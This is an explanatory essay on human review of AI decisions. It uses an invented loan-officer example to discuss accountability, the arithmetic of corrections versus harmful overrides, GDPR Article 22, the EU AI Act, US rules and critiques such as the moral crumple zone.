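# Human review of AI decisions: what it does for accountability and for accuracy

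## What human review is and what it is meant to achieve

Human review of AI decisions means that a person checks what an AI system recommends or decides and has some power to change it. Banks, hospitals, courts, welfare agencies and online platforms use it, and a growing number of laws require it. Its supporters usually want someone to answer for the decision and someone to catch the system's mistakes. An arrangement can achieve one of these goals while failing at the other.

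In an invented case, Ana runs a bakery and asks her bank for 20,000 euros to replace an oven. The bank's AI system compares her file with the records of past borrowers, estimates a high chance that she will not repay, and recommends refusal. The decision takes effect only when a loan officer, Tomas, signs it. Tomas is the reviewer, the person who sees the AI's output and can accept or change it. Granting the loan against the recommendation would be an override.

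Tomas also knows that Ana's two late payments last year fell in the months when the city had dug up her street, and that the street is now open again. Facts about a case that the reviewer has and the AI lacks are called private information. They are one of the better reasons to think that a reviewer could improve on a system that is more accurate than he is overall.

### Where the person stands

Tomas's bank has put a human in the loop, which means a person must approve or change the AI's output before it takes effect. The bank could instead have let the system send out refusals by itself while a supervisor, often described as "on the loop", watched the stream of decisions and stopped any that looked wrong. Or it could have let every refusal go out and had a person look at Ana's case only if she appealed.

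The form of review affects which mistakes a reviewer can find. An officer who must sign off each decision receives every file but might not read it. A supervisor has to notice the unusual case among many ordinary ones. Someone who hears appeals sees only the decisions that people object to, and so misses loans that were wrongly approved, because the borrowers don't appeal. Online platforms work partly on the appeals model. As a contributor to Verfassungsblog (2025) pointed out, an algorithm may make the first decision about a post, and under the EU's Digital Services Act "appropriately qualified staff" become involved only afterwards.

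The boundaries are not sharp. In *Humans in the Loop*, the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define a human in the loop as an individual involved in a single, particular decision made in conjunction with an algorithm, which includes some people whom others would place on the loop. The definition also doesn't require the person to be effective, so if Tomas signs two hundred refusals an hour without opening a file, he is still in the loop. That seems the right way to define the term, since it leaves open whether he achieves anything.

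The reviewer's purpose is often unclear too. Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers rarely say what they want the person to do, and they list nine possible roles. The most obvious is correcting the system, which covers factual errors, recommendations that are sensible in general but wrong for this applicant (Ana's roadworks), and bias. A reviewer may also be there to take over when the system breaks down, give reasons, show respect for the person affected, bear responsibility, or slow things down. Other reviewers are there to connect the system with its users, protect jobs, or just show that somebody did something. Several of these roles have nothing to do with accuracy, and a regulator might reasonably accept a less accurate process to get one of them. But the regulator should then say which role it wants, because a reviewer whose job is to give Ana a respectful hearing needs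 to be trained and assessed differently from one whose job is to find errors.

### What it takes to be accountable

Politicians and officials use "accountability" to praise almost any well-run institution, which makes it hard to tell whether a given arrangement has it. Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht University, proposed a narrower meaning that one can check against the facts in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is an identifiable person or organisation obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a superior, a court, an auditor or a professional body, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

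Suppose the bank refuses Ana and she complains to a financial ombudsman. The bank has to explain the refusal. The ombudsman asks whether Tomas looked at the dates of the late payments, and concludes that he should have. The bank may then have to reopen the application, and Tomas may get a reprimand. This example has all the parts of an accountability relationship, which fails if any of them is missing. There is no obligation if the bank is free to ignore the ombudsman, and there is no forum if Tomas types his reasons into a log that nobody with any authority reads. Bovens likewise argues that transparency gives a forum material to work with but does not by itself put anyone's conduct under scrutiny.

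Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some think that reporting, explaining and debating are enough. Bovens thinks sanctions must also be possible, even if none are imposed, because that possibility separates being held to account from merely handing over information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", partly because many ombudsmen get people redress without the power to formally punish anyone, and partly because a forum can also approve of what it finds.

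The actor can be an organisation, which matters a good deal for AI because many people can contribute to one decision. Ana's refusal involved the firm that built the model, the analysts who chose the past records, the manager who decided how much risk was too much, and Tomas. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can hold the whole organisation responsible, so that it doesn't have to find out who did what. It can start with whoever is at the top. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution, which takes much more investigation but which Bovens considers morally more adequate than blaming people for their rank or membership.

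A bank could automate its refusals completely and still be accountable for them, as long as someone can make it explain itself and bear the consequences. A reviewer's signature is one way to identify someone to hold accountable. Whether it is a good way is legally disputed, but it is certainly not enough to ensure accountability. A reviewer may also make a process look more accountable than it is. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, describes research in which a person's involvement suggests to the public that someone will answer if things go wrong. It warns that this trust may be unwarranted when the person has no real influence.

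None of this shows whether the loan decision was right. If Ana would in fact have repaid, the refusal was a mistake, though the ombudsman's inquiry makes it an accountable one. A decision can also be accurate when nobody is accountable for it. Suppose the system automatically refuses another applicant who would have defaulted, the letter gives no reasons, and he has no office to complain to. Accountability and accuracy may still influence each other, since an officer who expects questions might read files more carefully, but that is an empirical claim that needs its own evidence.

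### Four things that can happen

The effect of review on accuracy depends on how the reviewer handles both right and wrong recommendations. Suppose Tomas reviews 1,000 applications, the AI's recommendation is right in 850 of them, and we somehow know which.

| | Tomas accepts | Tomas overrides |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right (850) | 765 right answers kept | 85 right answers spoiled |
| AI was wrong (150) | 90 errors missed | 60 errors caught |

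Two rates summarise the table. The correction rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer turns into right ones, here 60 out of 150, or 40%. The harmful override rate is the share of right outputs that he turns into wrong ones, here 85 out of 850, or 10%. Tomas is four times as likely to override a bad recommendation as a good one, so he has some ability to tell them apart. But because the AI was right far more often than it was wrong, he leaves the bank with 825 right decisions, where the AI alone would have given it 850. How good a reviewer has to be to improve on the AI's results depends on how accurate the AI is, and a short formula gives the break-even point.

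A bank could not easily fill in this table because it never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. This is one reason so much of the research uses tasks with known answers. The loan case is also simpler than many real ones because it has only two options. When there are more, as in medical diagnosis, a reviewer who overrides a wrong output may replace it with another wrong answer.

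Organisations can easily count overrides, but the count is not very informative. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, lists both error detection rate and override frequency as possible measures in its self-assessment document, *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). Tomas made 145 overrides. If 85 of them had been corrections and 60 had been mistakes, he would have improved on the AI, but the count would have been the same. A low count is just as ambiguous, since it may come from an inattentive reviewer or an excellent system.

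*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats the task as signal detection, the психological study of how people pick out a real signal, such as an aircraft on a radar screen, from noise. Here the signal is a wrong output. The theory distinguishes between how well Tomas can tell wrong recommendations from right ones and his threshold, meaning how suspicious he has to be before he acts. If his manager tells him to be more sceptical, only his threshold changes, so he will catch more errors but also overturn more right recommendations. To catch more errors without overturning more right recommendations, he needs something that helps him tell them apart, such as better information about the applicant or about where the system tends to fail.

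Reviewers can give an AI's recommendation too much weight or too little. Giving it too much is called automation bias, and it tends to leave the AI's errors in place. Tomas would show this bias if he assumed the refusal was sound because a computer had produced it, and never looked at the dates. Giving it too little is called automation neglect, and it tends to replace right answers with wrong ones. Tomas would show this if one bad recommendation last month led him to dismiss good ones now. The same reviewer may do both on the same day. An override is not necessarily a sign of neglect, though, since Tomas may have private information that justifies it.

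### Better than what?

Getting 825 decisions right out of 1,000 means little without a comparison. Suppose Tomas would have got 750 right without the AI. A complete study of the branch would then report three figures: 75% for the person alone, 85% for the AI alone, and 82.5% for the person with the AI.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes augmentation, where a person with AI does better than the person alone, from synergy, where the two together do better than either alone. Tomas's branch has augmentation, by 7.5 percentage points, but no synergy, because it falls 2.5 points short of the AI alone. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise that the system makes loan officers more accurate, even though the loan officer makes the system less accurate.

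Both patterns occur in real data. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same design, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI on several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. The AI's accuracy therefore cannot explain why the combination did better than either alone on the birds but worse than the AI alone on the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues offer the plausible hypothesis that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves over the machine.

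Which comparison to use depends on the decision. If a person must decide, for legal or ethical reasons, the bank can't use the AI alone, so it should judge whether to buy the tool by augmentation, which means that the person does better with the AI than without it. If the bank already has the tool and wants to know whether Tomas's review makes its decisions more accurate, it should compare the reviewed result with the AI alone. Synergy is more demanding, because the pair must beat both the AI alone and the person working unaided. A bank that could choose any of the three arrangements and cared only about accuracy would want synergy before paying for both an officer and an AI.

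Many studies cannot address the second and third of these decisions because they did not measure the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a pooled analysis of experiments with generative AI, includes 1,955 results that compare people with AI to people alone, but only 171 of these also include the AI alone. Readers should therefore check whether a claim that "human plus AI performed better" means better than people alone, the AI alone, or both.

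### When oversight counts as effective

Researchers have only recently tried to agree on what makes review successful. In the summer of 2025, specialists in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents the framework that came out of the meeting. Its working definition of human oversight is a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or legal provisions indicate that they should. The oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely and less severe.

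Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding forms of human review. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, as Tomas would if the software crashed. Error detection requires him to recognise an inadequate recommendation and decide whether to override it. Synergy requires him to correct the bad recommendations and leave the good ones alone, so that he and the system together outperform either alone. This is the only level at which Gaube and colleagues explicitly count the risks that the reviewer himself introduces. Those risks matter in Tomas's case because he detects errors but lowers accuracy overall, correcting 60 answers and spoiling 85.

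Under their definition, someone who studies a year of decisions, notices that the system penalises every shop on a street with roadworks, and has it retrained is also exercising oversight. That person may prevent more bad refusals than Tomas could by reviewing files one at a time.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025) draws on earlier work to list four conditions a reviewer needs before any of this is possible: a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the agency to override when appropriate, and intentions that fit the role. Tomas could lack any of these. His screen might have no button for granting the loan, or might show a score without the payment dates. His manager might question every override, or pay him by the number of files he closes. The EDPS checklist turns some of these conditions into things an auditor could look for, such as a job description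 that expressly mentions overriding, a maximum workload per shift, and authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal.

Measuring effectiveness by harm is different from counting errors. Wrongly refusing Ana and wrongly lending to someone who will default hurt different people by different amounts, so a reviewer who makes more mistakes of the milder kind could still reduce harm overall. The measure that Gaube and colleagues propose also leaves out accountability, which the EDPS lists among the outcomes that effective oversight should improve. By the EDPS's standard, Tomas might earn some credit for being the person who has to explain himself to the ombudsman, even in a year when the bank would have made fewer mistakes without him.

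## The argument that human review creates accountability

Lawmakers often argue that human review creates accountability, but they seldom spell out why. The argument is that a named person, unlike software, can answer for a decision, because he can explain it, take questions about it and suffer consequences. Because he knows this, the argument goes, he takes care, and the people affected have someone to appeal to. Anyone who gives Tomas credit for having to explain himself, even in a year when he made the bank less accurate, is relying on this argument.

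### Which steps need evidence

The argument starts from Bovens's definition of accountability, under which an actor has to justify its conduct to a forum and may face consequences. A chatbot could write Ana a fluent and perhaps correct explanation of why the bank refused her. But software has no job, money or licence to lose, so nobody can hold it to account. Because this point is conceptual, no experiment could refute it.

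However, a bank that automates its refusals can still answer to an ombudsman, so the AI's inability to answer for a decision does not by itself show that a person must review it. The argument also needs the premise that a reviewer adds something the bank as a whole lacks. The most plausible addition is someone who has considered the particular case. A bank that refused Ana automatically could explain how its model works and what data went into it, but it could not produce anyone who had thought about the roadworks.

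The second step is only partly conceptual, because it also depends on facts about the reviewer. People in general can give reasons and suffer penalties, but Tomas may not be able to give the reasons for this refusal. If he signed it along with two hundred others that hour, he would honestly have to tell the ombudsman that he doesn't know them.

The third step is entirely empirical. If Tomas overrides the system and the borrower defaults, the loss is attributed to him, but if he accepts a wrong refusal, the bank will probably never find out. An officer who fears consequences might read files more carefully, or might just agree with the computer. Only experiments on whether responsibility changes a reviewer's work can show which is more common.

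For the fourth step, the rules show whether Ana has a right to reach a person, but finding out whether people use such a right, and whether it gets wrong decisions changed, requires evidence. Someone other than Tomas could hear her appeal, and probably should, since Tomas would be judging his own work. So this step supports having an appeals office at least as well as it supports having a person sign every refusal.

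### Decisions made "solely" by machine

The EU's main privacy law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Its Article 22 gives people a right not to face decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on them or affect them about as seriously. The preamble gives the example of an online credit application being refused automatically.

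An organisation may automate such a decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

If Tomas takes a real part before the bank decides, the decision is therefore not solely automated. Article 22's restriction on automated decisions does not apply, and the bank has no duty under that article to give Ana a human hearing. If nobody takes a real part, she can demand a hearing with a person afterwards. Whether Tomas's involvement leaves her better off depends on how good his review is.

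This gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer who does very little. Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) quotes early guidance from European data protection authorities that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and similar advice from the British regulator that a decision a person merely rubber-stamps still falls under Article 22. Policies that use the word "meaningful" do not define it precisely, but Green finds that they commonly require the reviewer to be able to disagree with the algorithm, to understand how it works, and to weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on its output.

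Britain has since written the idea into its own version of the GDPR. According to the text on the London law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics.

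The leading European case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the EU's highest court, the CJEU. Lawyers usually call it SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had turned down a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

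The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. A German court had found that banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. The Court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank, which might have that duty, generally would not have the information to fulfil it. The Court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. It left the German court to decide whether national law validly authorised the scoring.

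So if Tomas's bank bought its scores from an agency and almost always followed them, his signature would not keep those scores outside Article 22. Ana's case is less clear because the bank runs its own system, and the Court relied partly on the gap in legal protection that can arise when three parties are involved. The Court also did not say how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly". Tomas accepts 855 of every 1,000 recommendations, which is a lot but not almost all.

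How often reviewers agree with the system seems a poor test of whether decisions are really automated, though Green notes that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that they are. Reviewers would also rarely override an excellent system, and a bank worried about the law could tell its officers to disagree more often, whatever was in the files.

The GDPR also uses the word "accountability", but applies it to the "controller", here the bank, rather than to people in Tomas's position. Article 5 makes the bank responsible for complying with the law's data protection principles and requires it to be able to demonstrate that it does. Human review is one way for the bank to meet its obligations.

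Article 22 may change, because the European Commission proposed amending it in a package called the Digital Omnibus. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the campaign group EDRi, reports that a draft compromise among the member states dropped the proposal, which EDRi had opposed as a weakening of the article. In October 2026, White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that the member states had agreed on their position and would next negotiate with the European Parliament.

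### The AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that assess whether a person is creditworthy, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

The article then lists what the system must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to understand its capacities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone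 acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

Statutes rarely name a psychological bias, and this one shows that the drafters did not simply assume that a reviewer would be effective. But the clause is weak because it concerns awareness of the bias, and Tomas could know about automation bias and still exhibit it. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the system.

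Article 14, which is about preventing harm, also mostly leaves out the accountability argument. It places duties on the companies that develop high-risk systems, and a separate article requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article makes the reviewer personally liable for missing an error.

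These rules do not apply yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through a second law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection* dates that law's entry into force to 27 July 2026. The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", published that month, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first is for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit assessment, and the second is for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.

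### Rules and proposals in the United States

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 22, but it has a growing set of rules and proposals, mainly for government agencies. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, telling federal agencies to arrange human oversight for high-impact uses of AI and, where appropriate, to offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal.

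In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) finds the same idea in the White House's more recent National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and in the public-sector rules that Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are developing. The states combine human review with inventories of AI systems, impact assessments and central oversight bodies. Spatola, a social psychologist, thinks this is real progress but says policymakers judge accountability too formally. They ask whether the agency disclosed the system, whether someone assessed it, and whether a person can technically step in. An agency could meet all three criteria even if its reviewers approve everything.

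Some American rules have tried to define what counts as a real review. Washington State's 2020 law on facial recognition requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions. California's privacy regulator went further in rules for businesses that it finalised in 2025. Under those rules, a human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This definition is close to the list of elements Green drew from earlier policies, but here too a business could satisfy it with a reviewer who makes its decisions worse.

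### The reviewer who has no answer

The simplest objection is that a reviewer without time, information or authority cannot answer for a decision. Suppose the ombudsman asks Tomas why he refused Ana. If he saw only a score, he can only repeat it. If he had eighteen seconds, he never formed a view. If his manager blocks overrides, he may have formed a view, but it made no difference. In each case, a useful explanation would have to come from someone else, such as the manager who set the quota.

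The EDPS's four conditions for effective oversight are meant to exclude such cases, but a reviewer who meets them at first may later stop doing so. Spatola reports that people who got direct answers from an AI relied on it more over time, which made them worse at noticing even obvious errors when it later failed. He proposes that agencies test whether staff can still detect failures after long exposure to a system, and check that staff can override it in practice as well as on paper.

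One response is to specify more exactly what a given reviewer can do and hold them responsible only for that. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) does this using the oracle machine, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. Here the source is the reviewer. A question counts as a "real query" only if the answer can send the program down different paths that lead to different outputs, so merely stopping the program does not count.

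This gives three kinds of involvement. "Trivial monitoring" has no real queries, so the person can only let the process finish or halt it. Tomas would be in this position if he could block a refusal letter but not grant the loan. An "endpoint action" has exactly one real query, at the end, and the person's answer is the output, which is roughly Tomas's actual job. An "involved interaction" has several real queries, with no limit set in advance. The system might ask Tomas whether the late payments had a temporary cause, recalculate, and then ask him what could stand in for a missing year of accounts.

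Each kind of review can carry a different sort of responsibility. Someone who can only press stop can answer for little beyond failing to press it. Someone who takes an endpoint action makes one choice, so it is fairly easy to say afterwards what they did. But they may have had only a probability to go on, and no way to tell whether the system had violated anyone's rights. Involved interaction gives the reviewer the most influence and the best understanding, but it is also the hardest kind to untangle afterwards, because every answer Tomas gives changes what the system asks next, and every question affects how he sees the case.

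Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable. It seems likely to be common, but the mathematics shows only that the kinds of involvement differ in what they can compute. The further claim about blame rests on an informal argument, which assumes that people can explain a process afterwards only as well as they could predict it. Yet good minutes often show where a long negotiation went wrong, even though nobody could have predicted its course. Chiodo and colleagues reply that even complete logs may not reveal how much the human's input mattered. But a forum does not always need to know that, because it can hold the bank responsible for the whole exchange and leave the bank to divide up the responsibility.

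The classification also does not account for how hard the reviewer's job is. A review that counts as an endpoint action still counts as one when the reviewer has to get through two hundred files an hour. Chiodo and colleagues therefore add a separate list of ways in which review fails, including too little time to react, too little power, poor training and lack of courage. They recommend that the law require at least an endpoint action, and preferably involved interaction, in high-stakes settings. They also recommend that organisations expect no more of reviewers than they are competent to do.

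### The moral crumple zone

A powerless reviewer may still take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator can similarly protect the system by absorbing the moral and legal blame, despite having had little control over it. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a person at the controls is easy to find and understand, while the causes of the failure may be scattered across years of design decisions.

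This objection accepts that review produces someone to question and punish, but says it may be the wrong person. If the bank reprimands Tomas over Ana's refusal and closes the matter, the process has included an explanation, a judgement and a consequence, which meets every part of Bovens's definition. But nobody has asked who gave him two hundred files an hour, and the next officer will make the same mistake. Chiodo and colleagues see this pattern in the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber test car, after which only the human operator faced criminal liability.

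In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for telling when a person is really in control, with autonomous weapons and self-driving cars in mind. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The tracing condition requires at least one person in the history of the system's design or use to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for it.

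Pressing a button or signing a file does not satisfy either condition. The bank's reason for refusing loans is that some borrowers will not repay. A system that penalises Ana for roadworks that have ended is not tracking that reason, and Tomas's approval does not change this unless he notices the problem. Under the tracing condition, if Tomas does not understand how the score works or where it tends to fail, he is not responsible just because he handled the file last. The bank must find someone else who meets the condition, perhaps the manager who approved the system. If nobody does, the bank is using a system that no one controls in the required sense.

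This is a good but partial answer to Elish, since it separates people who control an outcome from people who are merely close to it. It is hard to apply, however. The bank and Ana may have different reasons, and someone must decide whose are relevant. The knowledge that tracing requires may also be spread over several people, none of whom has enough of it. Nor does control guarantee accountability, since an engineer could fully satisfy the tracing condition and never have to explain anything to anyone.

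Courts will have to divide responsibility in some other way when several people contributed. Chiodo and colleagues suggest drawing on British cases about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Workers had often been exposed at several firms, and doctors could not show which exposure caused the disease. In 2006 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held each firm liable in proportion to its share of the exposure, even without proof that the firm had caused the illness. Parliament changed the rule for mesothelioma later that year to let victims recover the full amount from any one of the firms. A court could similarly make a developer and a bank pay for having raised the risk of a wrong decision. Chiodo and colleagues are wary of making the reviewer solely liable under any of their three arrangements, except perhaps for malice or serious negligence.

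### Who benefits from the reviewer

Green's broader objection is that requiring human review can make accountability worse, because it protects the people who chose the system. He collected 41 documents on how people should oversee algorithms in government: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about controversial risk-scoring tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty, many of them modelled on the GDPR, restrict solely automated decisions. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and the remaining seven require human input to be meaningful.

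Green finds two flaws in all three approaches. First, experiments and court data show that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. Second, the policies therefore legitimise flawed tools, because an agency worried about an algorithm's errors can adopt it anyway and point to the human as the safeguard. Green argues that if officials do not trust a tool without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it.

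Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 decision of the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction, because the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no point in using it if it may not change any. This argument goes slightly too far, since a score could properly influence other sentences without having affected this one. But it is hard to see how anyone could check whether a score affected a particular sentence. Judges may not know how much a number influenced them, and Green cites evidence that people often don't.

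The second flaw also affects who takes the blame. Green says vendors and agency leaders can praise the algorithm as better than human judgement and then, when someone objects, point to the human who makes the final decision. Austria's public employment service promoted its system for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, but defended it as only a "second opinion". When things go wrong, leaders can blame the staff, as Detroit's police chief did after a false facial recognition match led to a wrongful arrest.

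Green's survey shows that many policies rely on human review and that none of those he examined requires anyone to test the reviewers with the tool beforehand. It does not measure whether agencies with reviewers escape blame more often than agencies without them. For that claim, Green relies on a handful of cases in which the blame-shifting was conspicuous. His sample of policies was also not random, and it predates the final AI Act. Still, the incentive he describes is plausible and does not depend on bad faith.

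Green goes further and argues that even perfect review would have this effect, because a well-supervised tool is harder to oppose. If a tool is unjust no matter how accurate it is, as critics say of police facial recognition, good review helps to entrench it. This seems right, but it is an objection to using such tools at all. If a tool has a legitimate purpose, making it more acceptable by improving it is hardly a fault of review.

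Green's remedy is to move the main burden from the reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would publish a written justification. It would first have to show that society should not ban the use outright. It would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how far the evidence supports trusting the algorithm. Green combines these two factors as follows.

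| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm less trustworthy | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| Algorithm more trustworthy | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit |

If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, it must also show that they can. Green would start with quick, cheap laboratory experiments on members of the public, then test the professionals who will use the tool. The agency could adopt the tool only if the results suggested that it would improve decisions and that the staff could oversee it. Monitoring would continue after adoption, because the way people use a tool can change.

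In a second stage, the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Green models this stage on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology, and on the federal procedure in which agencies publish a proposed rule and respond to comments. A private bank has no obvious equivalent, although a financial regulator could demand the same evidence.

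The proposal makes the people who choose the tool answer to a forum before it can do any harm, which a reviewer's signature never does. It does less for the individual applicant, because a council that approves a lending or benefits system in March cannot foresee the roadworks that will cause the system to make errors in June. Someone must still be able to reopen a case like Ana's. Green does not propose to abolish human review or make operators immune. He would judge operators by whether the agency should have been using the tool at all, and whether anyone could reasonably have done the oversight the agency expected of them.

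## When a reviewer raises or lowers accuracy: the arithmetic

Green wants agencies to test their reviewers before relying on them. A short formula shows what such a test has to measure.

A decision can end up right in two ways. Either the AI was right and the reviewer left its output alone, or the AI was wrong and the reviewer repaired it. Write A for the AI's accuracy, c for the correction rate and h for the harmful override rate. The AI is right in a share A of cases, and the reviewer keeps a share 1 − h of those. It is wrong in the remaining 1 − A, and the reviewer repairs a share c of those. So:

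accuracy after review = A(1 − h) + (1 − A)c

For Tomas, this is 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.40, which gives the same 82.5% as counting his decisions one by one. Subtracting A leaves the change that the reviewer makes, (1 − A)c − Ah, or the errors repaired minus the right answers spoiled. Review raises accuracy only if the first term is larger, which means:

c / h > A / (1 − A)

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same condition for AI models that revise existing answers. The condition follows from counting right and wrong answers, so it holds exactly for any set of cases where we know whether each answer was right before and after review.

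| AI accuracy | c must be more than this many times h | Highest h at which a reviewer who catches every error breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 33% |
| 85% | 5.7 | 18% |
| 90% | 9 | 11% |
| 95% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 98% | 49 | 2.0% |
| 99% | 99 | 1.0% |

Tomas's ratio of c to h is 4, but he would need a ratio of 5.7 to improve the accuracy of his bank's system. With the same two rates, he would improve any system that was right less than 80% of the time.

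### One reviewer, two systems

Suppose the bank replaces Tomas with Marta, who corrects half of the AI's errors and overturns only 5% of its right answers. She reviews 10,000 decisions from each of two systems.

| | System that is right 90% of the time | System that is right 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right before review | 9,000 | 9,800 |
| Errors repaired | 500 | 100 |
| Right answers spoiled | 450 | 490 |
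| Right after review | 9,050 (90.5%) | 9,410 (94.1%) |

Marta is equally skilled in both columns, but the better system leaves her a fifth as many errors to catch and slightly more right answers to wrongly overturn. Her ratio of 10 is just above the 9 needed to break even on the first system and far below the 49 needed on the second. To break even on the second system while still catching half the errors, she could overturn no more than about 1% of the right answers.

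When there are only two options, review helps if and only if more than half of the overrides are right. Marta overrides the 98% system 590 times, and only 100 of those overrides are right. A bank can therefore find out whether she beats the AI by checking only her overrides.

Such a check does not show how many errors she and the AI both missed. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) gives an example from 48 forecast reports on Singapore's electricity demand. Rechecking the five reports on which two procedures disagreed was enough to prove that the procedures were equally accurate, but rechecking all 48 showed that each had got only eight right.

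A reviewer's own test score is a poor guide to how often the reviewer will correct wrong answers or make right ones wrong. Bui and Mai had two language models check a third model's answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions, of which 786 were right. Both reviewers had scored 803 when they answered the questions alone. One corrected 98 errors but made 122 right answers wrong, which lowered the total to 762. The other corrected 93 and made 66 wrong, which raised it to 813. The arithmetic is the same for human reviewers.

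Scores from before and after review do not show how often the reviewer corrects errors or spoils right answers. Reitich discusses a published test in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 maths problems and its score fell from 191 to 183. It might have corrected none of its nine errors and spoiled eight right answers, or corrected all nine and spoiled 17. In the first case the reviewer needs help finding errors, and in the second it needs to leave more answers unchanged.

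### Reviewers who are less accurate than the AI

A person who is less accurate than the AI can improve on it, but only by deferring to it much of the time. In-Mind describes a fictional medical system, DocBot, that is right 90% of the time and works with doctors who are right 80% of the time. If the doctors always substituted their own diagnosis, the hospital's accuracy would be 80%.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the more realistic case in which people follow some of the advice. It assumes that people and the AI make their errors independently, and that people never change an answer the AI agrees with. Under these assumptions, a doctor corrects the AI only if she is right on her own and rejects its wrong advice, and she makes a harmful override only if she is wrong on her own and rejects right advice.

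Berger and colleagues used ten datasets, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes, to estimate how people treat advice they disagree with. People rejected wrong advice 80% of the time but adopted right advice only 34% of the time.

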